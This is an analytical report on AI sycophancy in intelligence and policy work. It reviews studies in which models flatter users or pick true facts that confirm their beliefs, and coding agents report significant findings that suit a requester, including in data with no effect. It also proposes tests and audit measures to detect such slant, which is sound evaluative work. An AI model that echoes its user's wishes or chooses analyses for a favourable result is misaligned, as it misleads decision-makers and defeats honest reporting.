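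Recorded Future's 2025 study warned about this loss of objectivity. The Chinese military has very likely adapted foreign models too. These would avoid some of this bias but bring in others, and the police scholars who distrusted ChatGPT would probably see them as the greater danger.

In June 2026 PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, published a warning against AI sycophancy. The West shares this concern, because a commander in any army is worse off if his software tells him what he wants to hear. But a government can train a model to contradict a colonel while leaving it unable to contradict the party. Such a model could do well on every test in which a user objects or hints at an answer, because its bias comes from its developer and not from the user.

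*Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, describes how authoritarian leaders' policies distort the data used to train machine learning models. These leaders have trouble finding out what is going on because officials fear them and nobody can criticize them openly. Machine learning seems to offer a way around this, since it can look for patterns in data without asking a frightened subordinate, but the data has the same problem because people hide their opinions and officials report the figures their superiors want. A model trained on this data produces findings that repeat the leader's assumptions. He then acts on them, which produces more data of the same kind.

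A leader might distrust one of two provinces that have equal unrest, and send 80 percent of his informers there and the rest to the other. If each informer files the same number of reports, the model receives four times as many reports of disloyalty from the distrusted province and rates it four times as dangerous. The leader then sends more informers there. This can happen even if nobody lies to him and the model has no bias toward telling him what he wants to hear.

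The argument predates ChatGPT and is mainly about governments watching their own populations, where policy shapes the data most. Leaders have less influence over the evidence about a foreign army, but they still have some because they decide where to point the satellites. More frequent satellite pictures of Iraq misled US analysts in a similar way, even though the US is a democracy and AI wasn't involved.

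Farrell, Newman and Wallace thought democracies were better placed to correct such errors, because journalists, courts and campaigners can expose a biased system and force the government to change it. But they would find this much harder with an AI analyst than with a policing program whose results people see in the street, because the analyst's instructions, archive and reports are all secret.

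## Why a confirming answer from a machine persuades

Policymakers will often be inclined to believe a slanted answer from an AI analyst, because the analyst has no career or party and its answer reads like the work of an expert who has read every report in the archive. An answer that agrees with them deserves some weight, but usually less than it seems to deserve.

### What a "yes" is worth

Suppose a leader is 60 percent sure that a neighboring state ordered a cyberattack, and an AI analyst reports that it did. As with an objection, he should multiply his odds by the probability of a confirming report if he is right, divided by the probability of a confirming report if he is wrong.

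If he thinks a confirming report is four times as likely when he is right as when he is wrong, his odds of being right rise from 1.5:1 to 6:1, or from 60 percent to about 86 percent. That would be correct if the system confirmed 80 percent of true beliefs and 20 percent of false ones.

But suppose the system leans toward whatever the user seems to believe, and confirms 95 percent of true beliefs and 90 percent of false ones. The ratio falls to 1.06, and he should end up only about 61 percent sure. He has gained 26 points of confidence from a report that justified a gain of one. Reading the report more carefully won't help, because both systems could produce the same words, and the difference lies in what they would have written if he had been wrong.

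If an AI analyst disagrees with 5 percent of an official's true beliefs and 10 percent of his false ones, he should pay attention when it disagrees. A disagreement halves the odds that his belief is true, so if he was 60 percent confident, he should now be 43 percent confident.

Repeated confirmation can also mislead a leader. Suppose he starts out about 60 percent sure, and three departments ask the same model and all get a yes. If he multiplies his odds by four each time, he will end up 99 percent sure. But three answers from one model reading the same reports are little more than one piece of evidence, so he should stay near the 86 percent that a single yes justifies, even if the model is honest. The 100-odd reports on Iraq's biological weapons had the same weakness, since they all came from one source, Curveball.

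### Where the authority comes from

People discount agreement from someone who has a reason to agree. When a deputy backs the president's view, everyone in the room knows the deputy wants to keep his job. A leader may not discount the same answer from software, because software has nothing to gain by agreeing. But preference training can make a model tend to agree with its user even without a motive, so the leader should discount its agreement too.

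Fluent writing also makes a confirming answer more persuasive. Readers treat clear, well-organized prose as a sign that the writer understands the subject. This is fairly reliable with human analysts, since someone with thin evidence tends to produce a draft full of gaps. But a language model can write a coherent and confident page about almost anything, including a wrong hypothesis. Some in the intelligence profession fear that analysts will give such text too much weight because it sounds authoritative, then pass it on in their own work, where colleagues will mistake it for real understanding.

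A busy analyst may also accept the machine's text with little checking. Her job then changes from working out what is going on to deciding whether a finished account is good enough. The model may already have influenced her by suggesting how to frame the problem and which explanations to compare. If models steer analysts toward the most common interpretation, several analysts could agree more than the evidence warrants, and a leader would mistake their agreement for independent support.

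The answer is also easy to cite. A cabinet that isn't persuaded by a leader's hunch might be persuaded by "the agency's system assesses it as likely." Its members haven't seen the request that produced the assessment, and they have no analyst to question about it. A leader who has oversold a threat, as in Rovner's account, can cite the answer without believing it.

### Advice that people call objective

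The fullest evidence on how flattering answers affect people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. For one test, they chose 2,000 posts by people who had described a dispute on an online forum, asked whether they had behaved badly, and been told that they had. The models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

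Many of these models are old, so the rates may have changed. The results of the experiments on people will probably hold up better. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either backed or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns. Those who got agreement felt more in the right than those who got criticism, by 62, 43 and 25 percent across the three experiments. They were also less willing to make amends, by 28, 21 and 10 percent. Yet they rated the replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for advice.

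One of these experiments tested whether advice is more persuasive when people think it comes from an AI. The researchers told some of the 801 participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. People thought less of the advice and trusted it less when they believed it came from an AI, but it changed their minds about as much.

The effect was stronger among participants who saw the adviser as objective, whether it was presented as a person or a machine. Participants often described models that merely echoed them as "objective," "fair," or "honest." This is worrying for intelligence work because supposed neutrality is one of the main arguments for using AI analysts. But Cheng and colleagues measured perceived objectivity and did not vary it, so some participants may have called the adviser objective because it had already convinced them.

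Judging a quarrel with a friend is also very different from assessing a foreign army. Every participant received either approval or criticism, so the experiments don't show what people would have concluded without advice.

### True facts, badly chosen

An AI analyst can mislead a policymaker by giving him evidence that fits what he already thinks, even if it never flatters him. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out how this would affect someone who reasons perfectly but assumes the AI chose its evidence without regard to his opinion.

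Suppose early reports lead 60 of 100 ministers to say that a neighboring country ordered an attack and 40 to say that it didn't. Each minister consults an AI that supplies the sort of evidence one would expect if that minister were right. After enough rounds, all 100 are nearly certain of their original answer, whatever really happened. Each feels better informed, but the group has learned nothing about whether the neighbor ordered the attack.

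Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people in an online guessing game. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. Most people in games like this guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two." Over three rounds, the participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them more sequences. Someone who has guessed "goes up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, because it fits the guess, but can see from 2-8-14 that the guess is wrong.

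| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Almost all its users got the rule wrong, and they became slightly more confident. The random list cut confidence by 57 points, which was warranted because 70 percent of that group hadn't found the rule either.

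The game took about five minutes, nobody had a position to defend, and no group played without an AI. It is still a good model of one part of intelligence work, where an analyst has a hypothesis and asks for more reports that bear on it.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether stricter honesty or better reasoning would solve the problem. A simulated user starts out undecided about whether a claim is true. In each round she states an opinion, and a chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence and shows her one. Each piece has a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth.

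An impartial chatbot picks at random which of two pieces of evidence to show the user. If she has just stated the false belief, she sees support for it 40 percent of the time, so on average she moves back toward the truth. A chatbot that never lies but is biased toward agreeing can show her support whenever either piece offers some, which is 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²), so on average she moves away from the truth. Each piece she sees multiplies her odds on the belief it supports by 1.5, so once she has seen a dozen more pieces for the false belief than against it, she is 99 percent sure of it.

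Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became 99 percent sure of the falsehood. With a chatbot that always flattered her and could invent evidence, she became that sure half the time. Limiting the chatbot to facts lowered the rate but didn't remove the danger. Even when it flattered her in only one reply in ten, it misled her significantly more often than an impartial one did.

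Warning the user also helped, but it did not fully solve the problem. A user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic could estimate how far to trust it, and she easily caught one that made things up most of the time to please her. She found it harder to catch a chatbot that chose among true facts, and this truthful chatbot misled her more than the one that made things up.

This matters for AI analysts because agencies rely heavily on sourcing. A report could cite a real intercept for every sentence and still mislead its reader in this way. The simulation can't show how often this would happen, because its simulated user has nobody else to ask, while a president has a cabinet, several agencies and the newspapers.

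### Which advice officials follow

People sometimes follow a machine even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. They may also follow it when its answer fits what they already think and discount it when it doesn't, which is called selective adherence. Selective adherence is the worse problem for politicization, because an official with automation bias would at least accept accurate bad news from a machine.

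Selective adherence can make a leader falsely confident even when the system is honest. Suppose an AI analyst is right 80 percent of the time, and a leader who is 60 percent sure of a false belief receives ten independent reports from it. On average, eight will contradict his belief and two will support it. All ten together should leave him almost certain that the belief is false, but if he counts only the two that support it, he becomes 96 percent sure that it is true.

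*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports a Dutch experiment in which 124 police officers were asked where they would go to help close off the area around a crime. An invented AI system recommended one of two locations. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which location police intuition favored. After a raid on a cash machine, for example, most officers expect the robbers to head for the highway. The officers trusted the system more when it recommended the place they would have chosen anyway, and the more they trusted a recommendation, the more likely they were to follow it. Explaining the system's reasoning made no significant difference.

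Selten and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the officers trusted only recommendations that confirmed their own judgment. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was about 5.3 when the system agreed with police intuition and 4.7 to 5.0 when it didn't, so even unwelcome advice scored above the midpoint. Some of the gap may be reasonable. An experienced officer has grounds for thinking that a system that contradicts her is more likely to be wrong, just as a doctor would doubt a thermometer that showed a healthy patient at 43 degrees. Selective adherence becomes a fault when officials are more confident in their own view than they should be, which will often be the case when they judge foreign intentions.

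The police study followed an experiment by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in which people assessed teachers with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance. Participants did not blindly follow a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, but they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Together with the result from Cheng and colleagues, this suggests that a machine's agreement persuades about as well as a person's. A machine has the advantage of agreeing more often and always being available.

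Experiments closer to national security have focused on automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with help from a human or an AI. How much people knew about AI strongly affected how much they relied on it. The task's difficulty also mattered, as did whether the researchers described the helper as highly competent. An agency that introduces its new AI analyst as a breakthrough may therefore change how much its officers rely on it before they see any results.

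*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The military group was less prone to automation bias and had better calibrated views of AI, which the paper suggests means that training in decision-making can reduce the risk. It also notes that officers in the middle or late stages of their careers, who are the ones who brief ministers, might behave differently. And people can resist automation bias but still show selective adherence, as the Dutch police did.

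### Evidence that AI advice helps

The strongest evidence against this worry is an experiment by Schwardmann and John Conlon, in which flattering AI advice still moved people away from their initial leanings. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and it offered 63 percent more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. The advice also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a right answer.

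The effect is modest, but it held across varied tasks, including choosing investments, forecasting the stock market and supporting public policies. People moved significantly closer together in 10 of the 30 tasks and significantly further apart in only one. With a much more sycophantic chatbot, the benefit shrank, but people still ended up no further apart than those who had no chat.

The result doesn't seem to depend on the study's chatbot being unusually restrained. Schwardmann and Conlon sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that their chatbot was about average in sycophancy. They found no clear trend toward more sycophancy in newer models. Participants rated the extra-sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable. Frequent users of AI benefited more from the advice than others did.

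This result and Cheng and colleagues' finding that participants preferred agreement can both be right, because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval of the user's conduct with criticism of it, while Schwardmann and Conlon compared a normal amount of agreement with much more. People may like an adviser who supports them but tire of one who does so excessively.

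In the number game, a sequence of three numbers could only fit a participant's guess or break it, so the participant learned nothing once the AI chose sequences that fitted. In Schwardmann and Conlon's tasks, however, the chatbot could explain the problem and mention things people had overlooked, which apparently helped them more than the bias hurt them. An AI analyst that can search thousands of reports should also have plenty to add, but the benefit probably depends on how much the user already knows. A policymaker who has read the intelligence every morning for a year has less to learn from another summary, while the flattery would affect him as much as anyone.

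### A leader who has already committed

The people in that experiment had almost nothing invested in their first opinion. They read about a task, clicked a button to show which way they leaned, and could change their minds a few minutes later without anyone knowing. A president who has told the country that a threat is real would have to back down in public to do the same.

This difference could matter even if the president learns from evidence as well as ordinary people do. Suppose an ordinary person would act on a belief if it were at least 50 percent likely to be true, but the president would find backing down so humiliating that he will act on it if it is even 20 percent likely. Both start at 60 percent, and an honest report cuts the odds by a factor of four, which lowers the probability to about 27 percent. The ordinary person changes course, but the president doesn't, even though he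 has read the report carefully and drawn the right conclusion.

A committed leader who mainly wants support can also quote the arguments on his side and leave out the rest. An AI that offers 63 percent more supporting arguments than opposing ones, as the chatbot in the experiment did, will give him plenty to quote.

AI advice can still help such a leader, especially if he consults it before he says anything in public. Public commitment comes in degrees, and much of the work in government happens before anyone has made a speech. Deputies and desk officers, who far outnumber presidents, may be in much the same position as the participants in the experiment, which gives some reason to expect that an AI analyst would improve their decisions.

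### The decision to attack Iran

The US decision to join the attack on Iran in 2026 shows that sound analysis can achieve little once a leader prefers another account. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues that the intelligence agencies did their job by assessing Iran's capabilities, warning that the Strait of Hormuz was vulnerable and identifying what they didn't know about the nuclear timeline.

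In early February, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, came to Washington and argued that a campaign could quickly shatter Iran's military and might bring down its government. According to press reports cited by Just Security, CIA Director John Ratcliffe called regime change "farcical" and Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismissed it with an obscenity. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the risks of an operation without recommending for or against it. Vice President JD Vance was skeptical about escalation, but the president still went to war.

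Just Security calls this "permission capture," meaning that good intelligence loses influence because the president values the people who let him act over those who complicate the decision. He needs only enough agreement to make the doubters look timid. The article claims that this also happened during the war, when leaked assessments described Iran's military as damaged but still dangerous while the White House kept announcing success.

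A more forgiving interpretation is that the president faced conflicting assessments and made a judgment that turned out badly. Just Security rejects this because his advisers spoke so bluntly. But their bluntest remarks were about regime change, and an adviser could think that goal absurd and still see a case for striking missile sites. Caine made no recommendation. The reporting also comes from people who were in the room or close to it, and they have reason to want their doubts on record now. The general point still holds, because warnings did reach the president and he preferred a rosier account.

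Some people suspect that flattering chatbots helped cause the war. In *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, Marcus discusses the study by Batista and Griffiths and wonders in passing whether its implications extend to "decisions about war." The question is not evidence, and the study was about guessing a rule for three numbers. Just Security's account explains the decision entirely through people and does not mention a chatbot.

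Good evidence for the claim would be a record showing that the president or an adviser asked a model about the attack, that the answer leaned toward the asker's view, and that someone then relied on it. Without such a record, the claim is speculation. The bleak memo Alex de Waal got from Claude is weak evidence against it, though an aide who asked for the case in favor of an attack might have received a very different memo.

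The president didn't need a chatbot to make the decision, because people around him were already willing to give him permission. AI could make permission easier to get in the next crisis. Netanyahu had to travel to Washington to make his case, while a model could write one in minutes for any aide who asked.

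## Tests and working rules that make an AI analyst harder to bend

An AI analyst may tell its readers what they want to hear, but it is much easier to check than a human analyst. An agency can ask it the same question twice with no memory of the first time, hide who wants the answer, keep an exact copy of it, and run it again on part of the evidence. Researchers have tried several of these checks on chatbots and coding agents, some with good results, but hardly anyone has tried them on intelligence work.

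### The same evidence with opposite wishes

In a paired test, the tester gives a model the same reports and question twice, once with a hint that the leader hopes for a yes and once with a hint that he hopes for a no. Each request goes to a fresh session, and the tester repeats both versions many times because a model's answers vary. The evidence is identical, so a consistent gap between the two sets of answers must come from the hint.

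Suppose an agency asks an AI model whether a neighboring state ordered a cyberattack on a port. The model's estimates average 45 percent when the question is worded neutrally, 60 percent when it says the leader hopes for a yes, and 35 percent when it says he hopes for a no. The two hopes produce averages 25 points apart, and the model's answer changes from "roughly even chance" to "likely" or "unlikely" on the same evidence. If single estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, 30 runs of each version measure the 25-point gap to within about 5 points, so chance can't explain it.

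The test measures how much the wish changes the answer, but not whether the answer is right. The correct figure might be 20 percent, so testers also need some questions with known answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each user's claim in advance as invalid, contested or unverifiable, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. Most questions about a foreign ruler's intentions would count as unverifiable, and for those the test can show that a model's answer changed but not which answer was wrong.

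A gap in points can also understate the problem when the probabilities are low. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, score a model by

S = log₁₀(share of yes answers when nudged toward yes ÷ share when nudged toward no)

A model that ignores the nudge scores zero. The estimates in the example score log₁₀(60/35), or about 0.23. A gap between 5 and 30 percent is also 25 points, but it scores 0.78 because the wish has made the threat look six times as probable. For warnings of rare disasters, the ratio is probably a better measure than the gap in points. On personal disputes, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, so it was about three times as likely to blame someone when the user suggested blame as when the user suggested innocence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13.

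Small differences in wording can spoil a paired test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which formatting changes that didn't affect meaning shifted accuracy by up to 76 points. The neutral request is especially sensitive to wording. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. The models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48 percent of the time. Naming both options first cut this to 31 percent, and "Should I go with Luna?" raised it to 71 percent. Depending on which of these counted as neutral, adding "right?" to the user's choice seemed to reduce agreement by 7 points, 1 point or 17 points. Comparing the answers given to users with opposite wishes avoids most of this problem.

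A model can also pass a test with fixed wording and still tell users what they want to hear. Many newer models in Parikh's panel resisted the hint "right?", but "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. An agency would have to keep writing new hints and withhold them from the vendor.

In a more serious example, *Inference after coding agents* repeated the experiment in which Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant effects that suited their beliefs. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agents did. Both newer models would have passed a paired test of beliefs. But when the researchers asked GPT-6-Luna for a "compelling, defensible finding" in data where nothing had any effect, it reported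 a significant one in 97 of 99 datasets.

### Replaying an analysis on part of the data

A second check can catch an agent that chose its method because it liked the result. It works in four steps.

1. Save the analysis that the agent chose, as working code.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, run the saved code on each, and sort them by whether the result looks at least as strong as the original.
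3. Give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original request, and count how often each copy picks the same analysis.
4. If the copies pick it more often where it looks strong, weaken the reported result accordingly.

The correction applies to the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. If p is the agent's reported value, a is the share of copies that choose the analysis where it looks strong, and b is the share that choose it elsewhere, then

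corrected p = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If fresh copies of the agent choose an analysis equally often whether or not its result looks strong, the choice didn't depend on the result and the p-value stays the same. In one trial, GPT-6-Luna had data on attitudes to welfare in 46 countries and a request from an imaginary pro-immigration think tank to lead with the most compelling finding. It tried six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate, at a p-value of 0.012. Fresh copies chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 replays where it looked strong and 32 of 500 where it didn't, so the corrected p-value was about 0.030. The agent had described its extra regressions as a "breadth check", but the correction doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

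The researchers also measured how often results stayed significant after 240 replays.

| Data | Significant by the agent's own figures | Significant after replay |
|---|---|---|
| Invented job program with no effect | 98% | 2% |
| Three real studies with a meaningless treatment | 97% | 6% |
| Invented program that raises employment by 6.2 points | 100% | 50% |
| Invented program that raises employment by 9.6 points | 100% | 88% |

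Replay removed nearly all the false findings, but also half of the true ones when the effect was moderate. A test chosen in advance would have caught 79 percent of those. An agency using replay would sometimes discard a correct warning, which might be a worse mistake in intelligence than in economics.

Asking agents to correct themselves works less well. GPT-6.1-Sol once counted 26 analyses it had tried and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70 to account for them. On other subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, so the size of the correction depended largely on chance differences between runs.

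Nobody seems to have replayed an AI analyst on intelligence reports. In principle, an agency could give fresh copies of the analyst random portions of an archive and see whether they stressed the same group of reports only when those reports pointed to a threat. The method assumes that the pieces of data are independent, and its inventors exclude events that unfold over time. Intelligence reports often share a source, so an agency would have to sample whole sources, as the immigration study sampled whole countries. Otherwise some of Curveball's 100-odd reports would turn up in every sample. A file of five intercepts is too small to sample.

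The method also assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and that nobody changed the request after seeing the data. It does not cover cases where a policymaker reads the first answer and then rewrites the question.

### Taking the wish out of the request

An agency can try to hide from the model which answer the requester wants. Software would remove the requester's name and office, and a second model would rewrite any stated opinion as a question.

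*Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared how GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to yes-or-no questions and to statements of the same claims. Sycophancy was almost absent for questions and 24 percentage points higher for statements. Turning statements into questions before the model answered reduced sycophancy, especially when a separate model did the rewriting. This worked much better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The tests were single exchanges with artificial prompts, on subjects such as hobbies and health where there was often no clear right answer.

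Bhalla and Gligorić also found the plain instruction unreliable. It made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and pushed two Claude models into disagreeing with users too much. They had more success with a worked set of steps in which the model considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought the gap close to zero in most of the six models, though Gemma 3 still leaned toward the user and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned further against the user than before. With these steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence. But the plain instruction allowed only a one-word answer, while the steps had the model write out its reasoning in five parts, so some of the improvement may come from reasoning at greater length.

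Removing the answer an official wants from a question can also remove useful information. Suppose an official writes: "The minister is sure our neighbor ordered the attack. Her contact at the port saw the equipment arrive. She must decide by Thursday whether to expel the ambassador." A crude rewrite would be, "Did the neighbor order the attack?" This removes the minister's opinion, but it also removes the contact's sighting, which is evidence, and the decision about the ambassador, which is the reason for the question. Without that context, the analyst could give a sound answer that doesn't help the minister decide by Thursday.

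One solution is to work in two stages. The model would first estimate the likelihood from the reports and the contact's sighting, without knowing what the minister thinks or has to decide. The agency would record that estimate, and only then would an analyst or a second model write the paper for her. The writer could choose what to discuss but could not change the odds, though the tone could still be slanted. The program that rewrites requests to remove opinions would also create another way to bias the estimate, since whoever controls it could drop the contact's sighting by calling it an opinion.

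Some questions reveal the answer the asker wants, no matter how carefully anyone rewords them. For example, if the Tren de Aragua question had left out the statute's terms, the White House would not have learned what it needed to know.

### Teaching officers how to ask

*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025), the main study of sycophancy in military AI, argues that design changes can never remove the problem completely and that armed forces must also train users. Kwik worries that sycophancy will reinforce officers' existing biases in the short run and lead organizations to trust the systems too much in the long run. Kwik's Dutch employer, the Asser Institute, gives an example in its summary, *Digital yes-men* (2025), of a system that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just taken shelter there. Developers could train models on exchanges that challenge mistaken assumptions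 and penalize agreement when it is wrong. Officers would learn to avoid language that triggers sycophancy.

The proposal is theoretical, and its second half is hard to apply because researchers disagree about which language to avoid. AISI found more sycophancy when users sounded more certain, and Bhalla and Gligorić found much the same. But in Parikh's test, the tentative "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" got 27 points more agreement than the confident "right?". Part of that gap may be because "maybe" makes the claim weaker and so easier to accept. An officer who learned to sound less sure might therefore get either less sycophancy or more. It is safer to advise officers to ask open questions and leave out their opinions. That would help an officer who wants the truth, but a leader who wants support could use the same lesson to get it.

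### Fixed versions and stored prompts

These tests are of little use if the system changes the next day. An agency can keep using the same version of the model and, for every report, store the system instructions, the request, the documents the model found and every answer it gave. An investigator could then rerun a disputed assessment with one change, such as removing an instruction added the night before or restoring two reports that had disappeared from the archive. The record would also show whether someone had asked the same question 20 times and kept only one answer.

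Reruns won't match exactly because identical inputs can produce different outputs, as Air University notes in its research question on tradecraft standards. When Parikh repeated part of the test on 91 models, their ranking hardly changed, but 22 of them switched between significant and nonsignificant results. A different answer on a single rerun is therefore poor evidence of tampering, and investigators would have to compare many runs. They would also need the old model, which the vendor may have withdrawn. Three of the models in Parikh's study became unavailable before it ended. An agency can avoid this problem by holding its own copy, but staying with one version for long also means keeping its faults and missing out on better models.

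Some in the intelligence profession propose that reports distinguish the machine's contribution from the analyst's and describe the prompts behind it. They want agencies to keep audit logs and review cases where an AI-derived judgment led to a mistake. They also recommend training in how models go wrong, the use of several models instead of one, and mandatory procedures for dissent. Nobody has published a trial of these measures as a package.

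One weakness is that whoever controls the record could hide it. A director who can withdraw 19 finished reports can presumably restrict access to a log. This would be harder if an inspector general, the ombudsperson or a congressional committee held copies. If the records were too sensitive to copy, the agency could deposit a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. The fingerprint would reveal a change but wouldn't force anyone to release the original. Officials might also learn to keep their wishes out of the system by phoning the person who types the request.

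### Several vendors' models side by side

An agency can give the same file to models from different companies and compare their answers. This could reveal a slant that one company has trained into its model, which a paired test would miss if the slant didn't depend on the user.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each of three models has a 30 percent chance of giving a wrong answer because a leader wants it. If their errors were independent, all three would do so in 2.7 percent of cases. If the same hints misled all of them, the figure could be close to 30 percent, and the second and third models would add almost nothing. Parikh found that a stated preference moved 105 of 106 models, from more than 20 vendors, in the same direction. The choices were trivial and had no right answer, so this doesn't prove that the models would share errors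 about a missile program, but it does suggest that agreement after a leading question deserves little trust.

Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement, because models differ a good deal in how far they move toward the answer a leader wants. If one model rates an event "likely" and two rate it "unlikely", an analyst has a reason to look at the evidence herself. The report would have to show all three answers, or a leader could pick the one he likes. Comparing the answers may also fail to reveal that somebody has removed two reports from the archive all three models use.

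### A dissenter on command

In Small Wars Journal, Woolley and McConnell describe an AI "Chief Skeptic" that would use analysis of competing hypotheses, a method the CIA's Richards Heuer set out for intelligence analysts. The analyst lists several explanations and asks how well each piece of evidence fits each of them. Evidence that fits them all equally well is no reason to prefer any of them, however alarming it sounds. The skeptic would also demand probabilities instead of vague assurances. Before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in 1986, Woolley and McConnell write, it would have asked managers for the chance of catastrophic failure given the data on the shuttle's seals.

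The method suits a machine because filling in a table of 200 reports and six explanations is tedious for a person. But everyone knows the skeptic has orders to object. If it objects to every plan, its objection is no evidence against this one, and a leader is right to ignore it. The skeptic therefore has to be able to concede that a plan is sound. Suppose it raises a grave objection to 80 percent of bad plans and 20 percent of sound ones. A leader who was 60 percent confident in his plan should lower his confidence to about 27 percent when he hears such an objection. He can make that adjustment only if he wants to know the skeptic's record on past plans, and that record takes years to build up.

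A model told to attack an assessment may also abandon a sound conclusion, as Balani and Panda's did. An agency should therefore have the skeptical model examine every major assessment, including the reassuring ones, and assign a second model to defend each. Woolley and McConnell report no trial of the idea.

### Trials on intelligence work

Studies of AI on intelligence tasks have mostly measured general competence. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes a study by John Borek and Seth Marcotte, supported by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They graded Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the office's rating scale for tradecraft and compared them with human analysts. The models did best on analysis of alternatives, relevance and clear argument, but were weak at describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty and separating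 facts from assumptions and judgments. A slant is easiest to hide in those weak areas. But grading one finished report can't show whether the reader's wishes influenced it, because the grader never sees what the model would have written for a reader who wanted the opposite conclusion.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, lists ways language models' tendencies conflict with the needs of intelligence work and proposes design principles to reduce the conflict. It tests these principles in a system that monitors posts on X and analyzes world events as they happen. The design affected the results, but the system was weak at handling deceptive content and at producing analysis, both of which a government's AI analyst would have to do.

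The US Air Force has asked how to verify compliance with ICD 203's requirement of political independence, and the question still has no published answer. A later, broader version of the question, Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, lists two student papers from 2025. In one, Andrew Keith had ChatGPT and DeepSeek classify the political objectives of historical wars. ChatGPT agreed with a human research team in 60 percent of cases and DeepSeek in 53 percent. The other, by Jonathan Nicholson, recommends letting models search uploaded documents to keep their knowledge current. As Air University describes them, neither paper tests what happens when someone wants a particular answer.

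A paired test would address that requirement directly, and it needn't be a large project. Fifty case files, with three versions of each request and 30 runs of each version, would produce 4,500 answers per model, about twice as many as Allen and Peterson collected for their test of framing. The cases would have to be invented, since a model's training data may include the outcome of a declassified case. Experienced analysts would have to write the files, and someone outside the agency's chain of command should keep the results.
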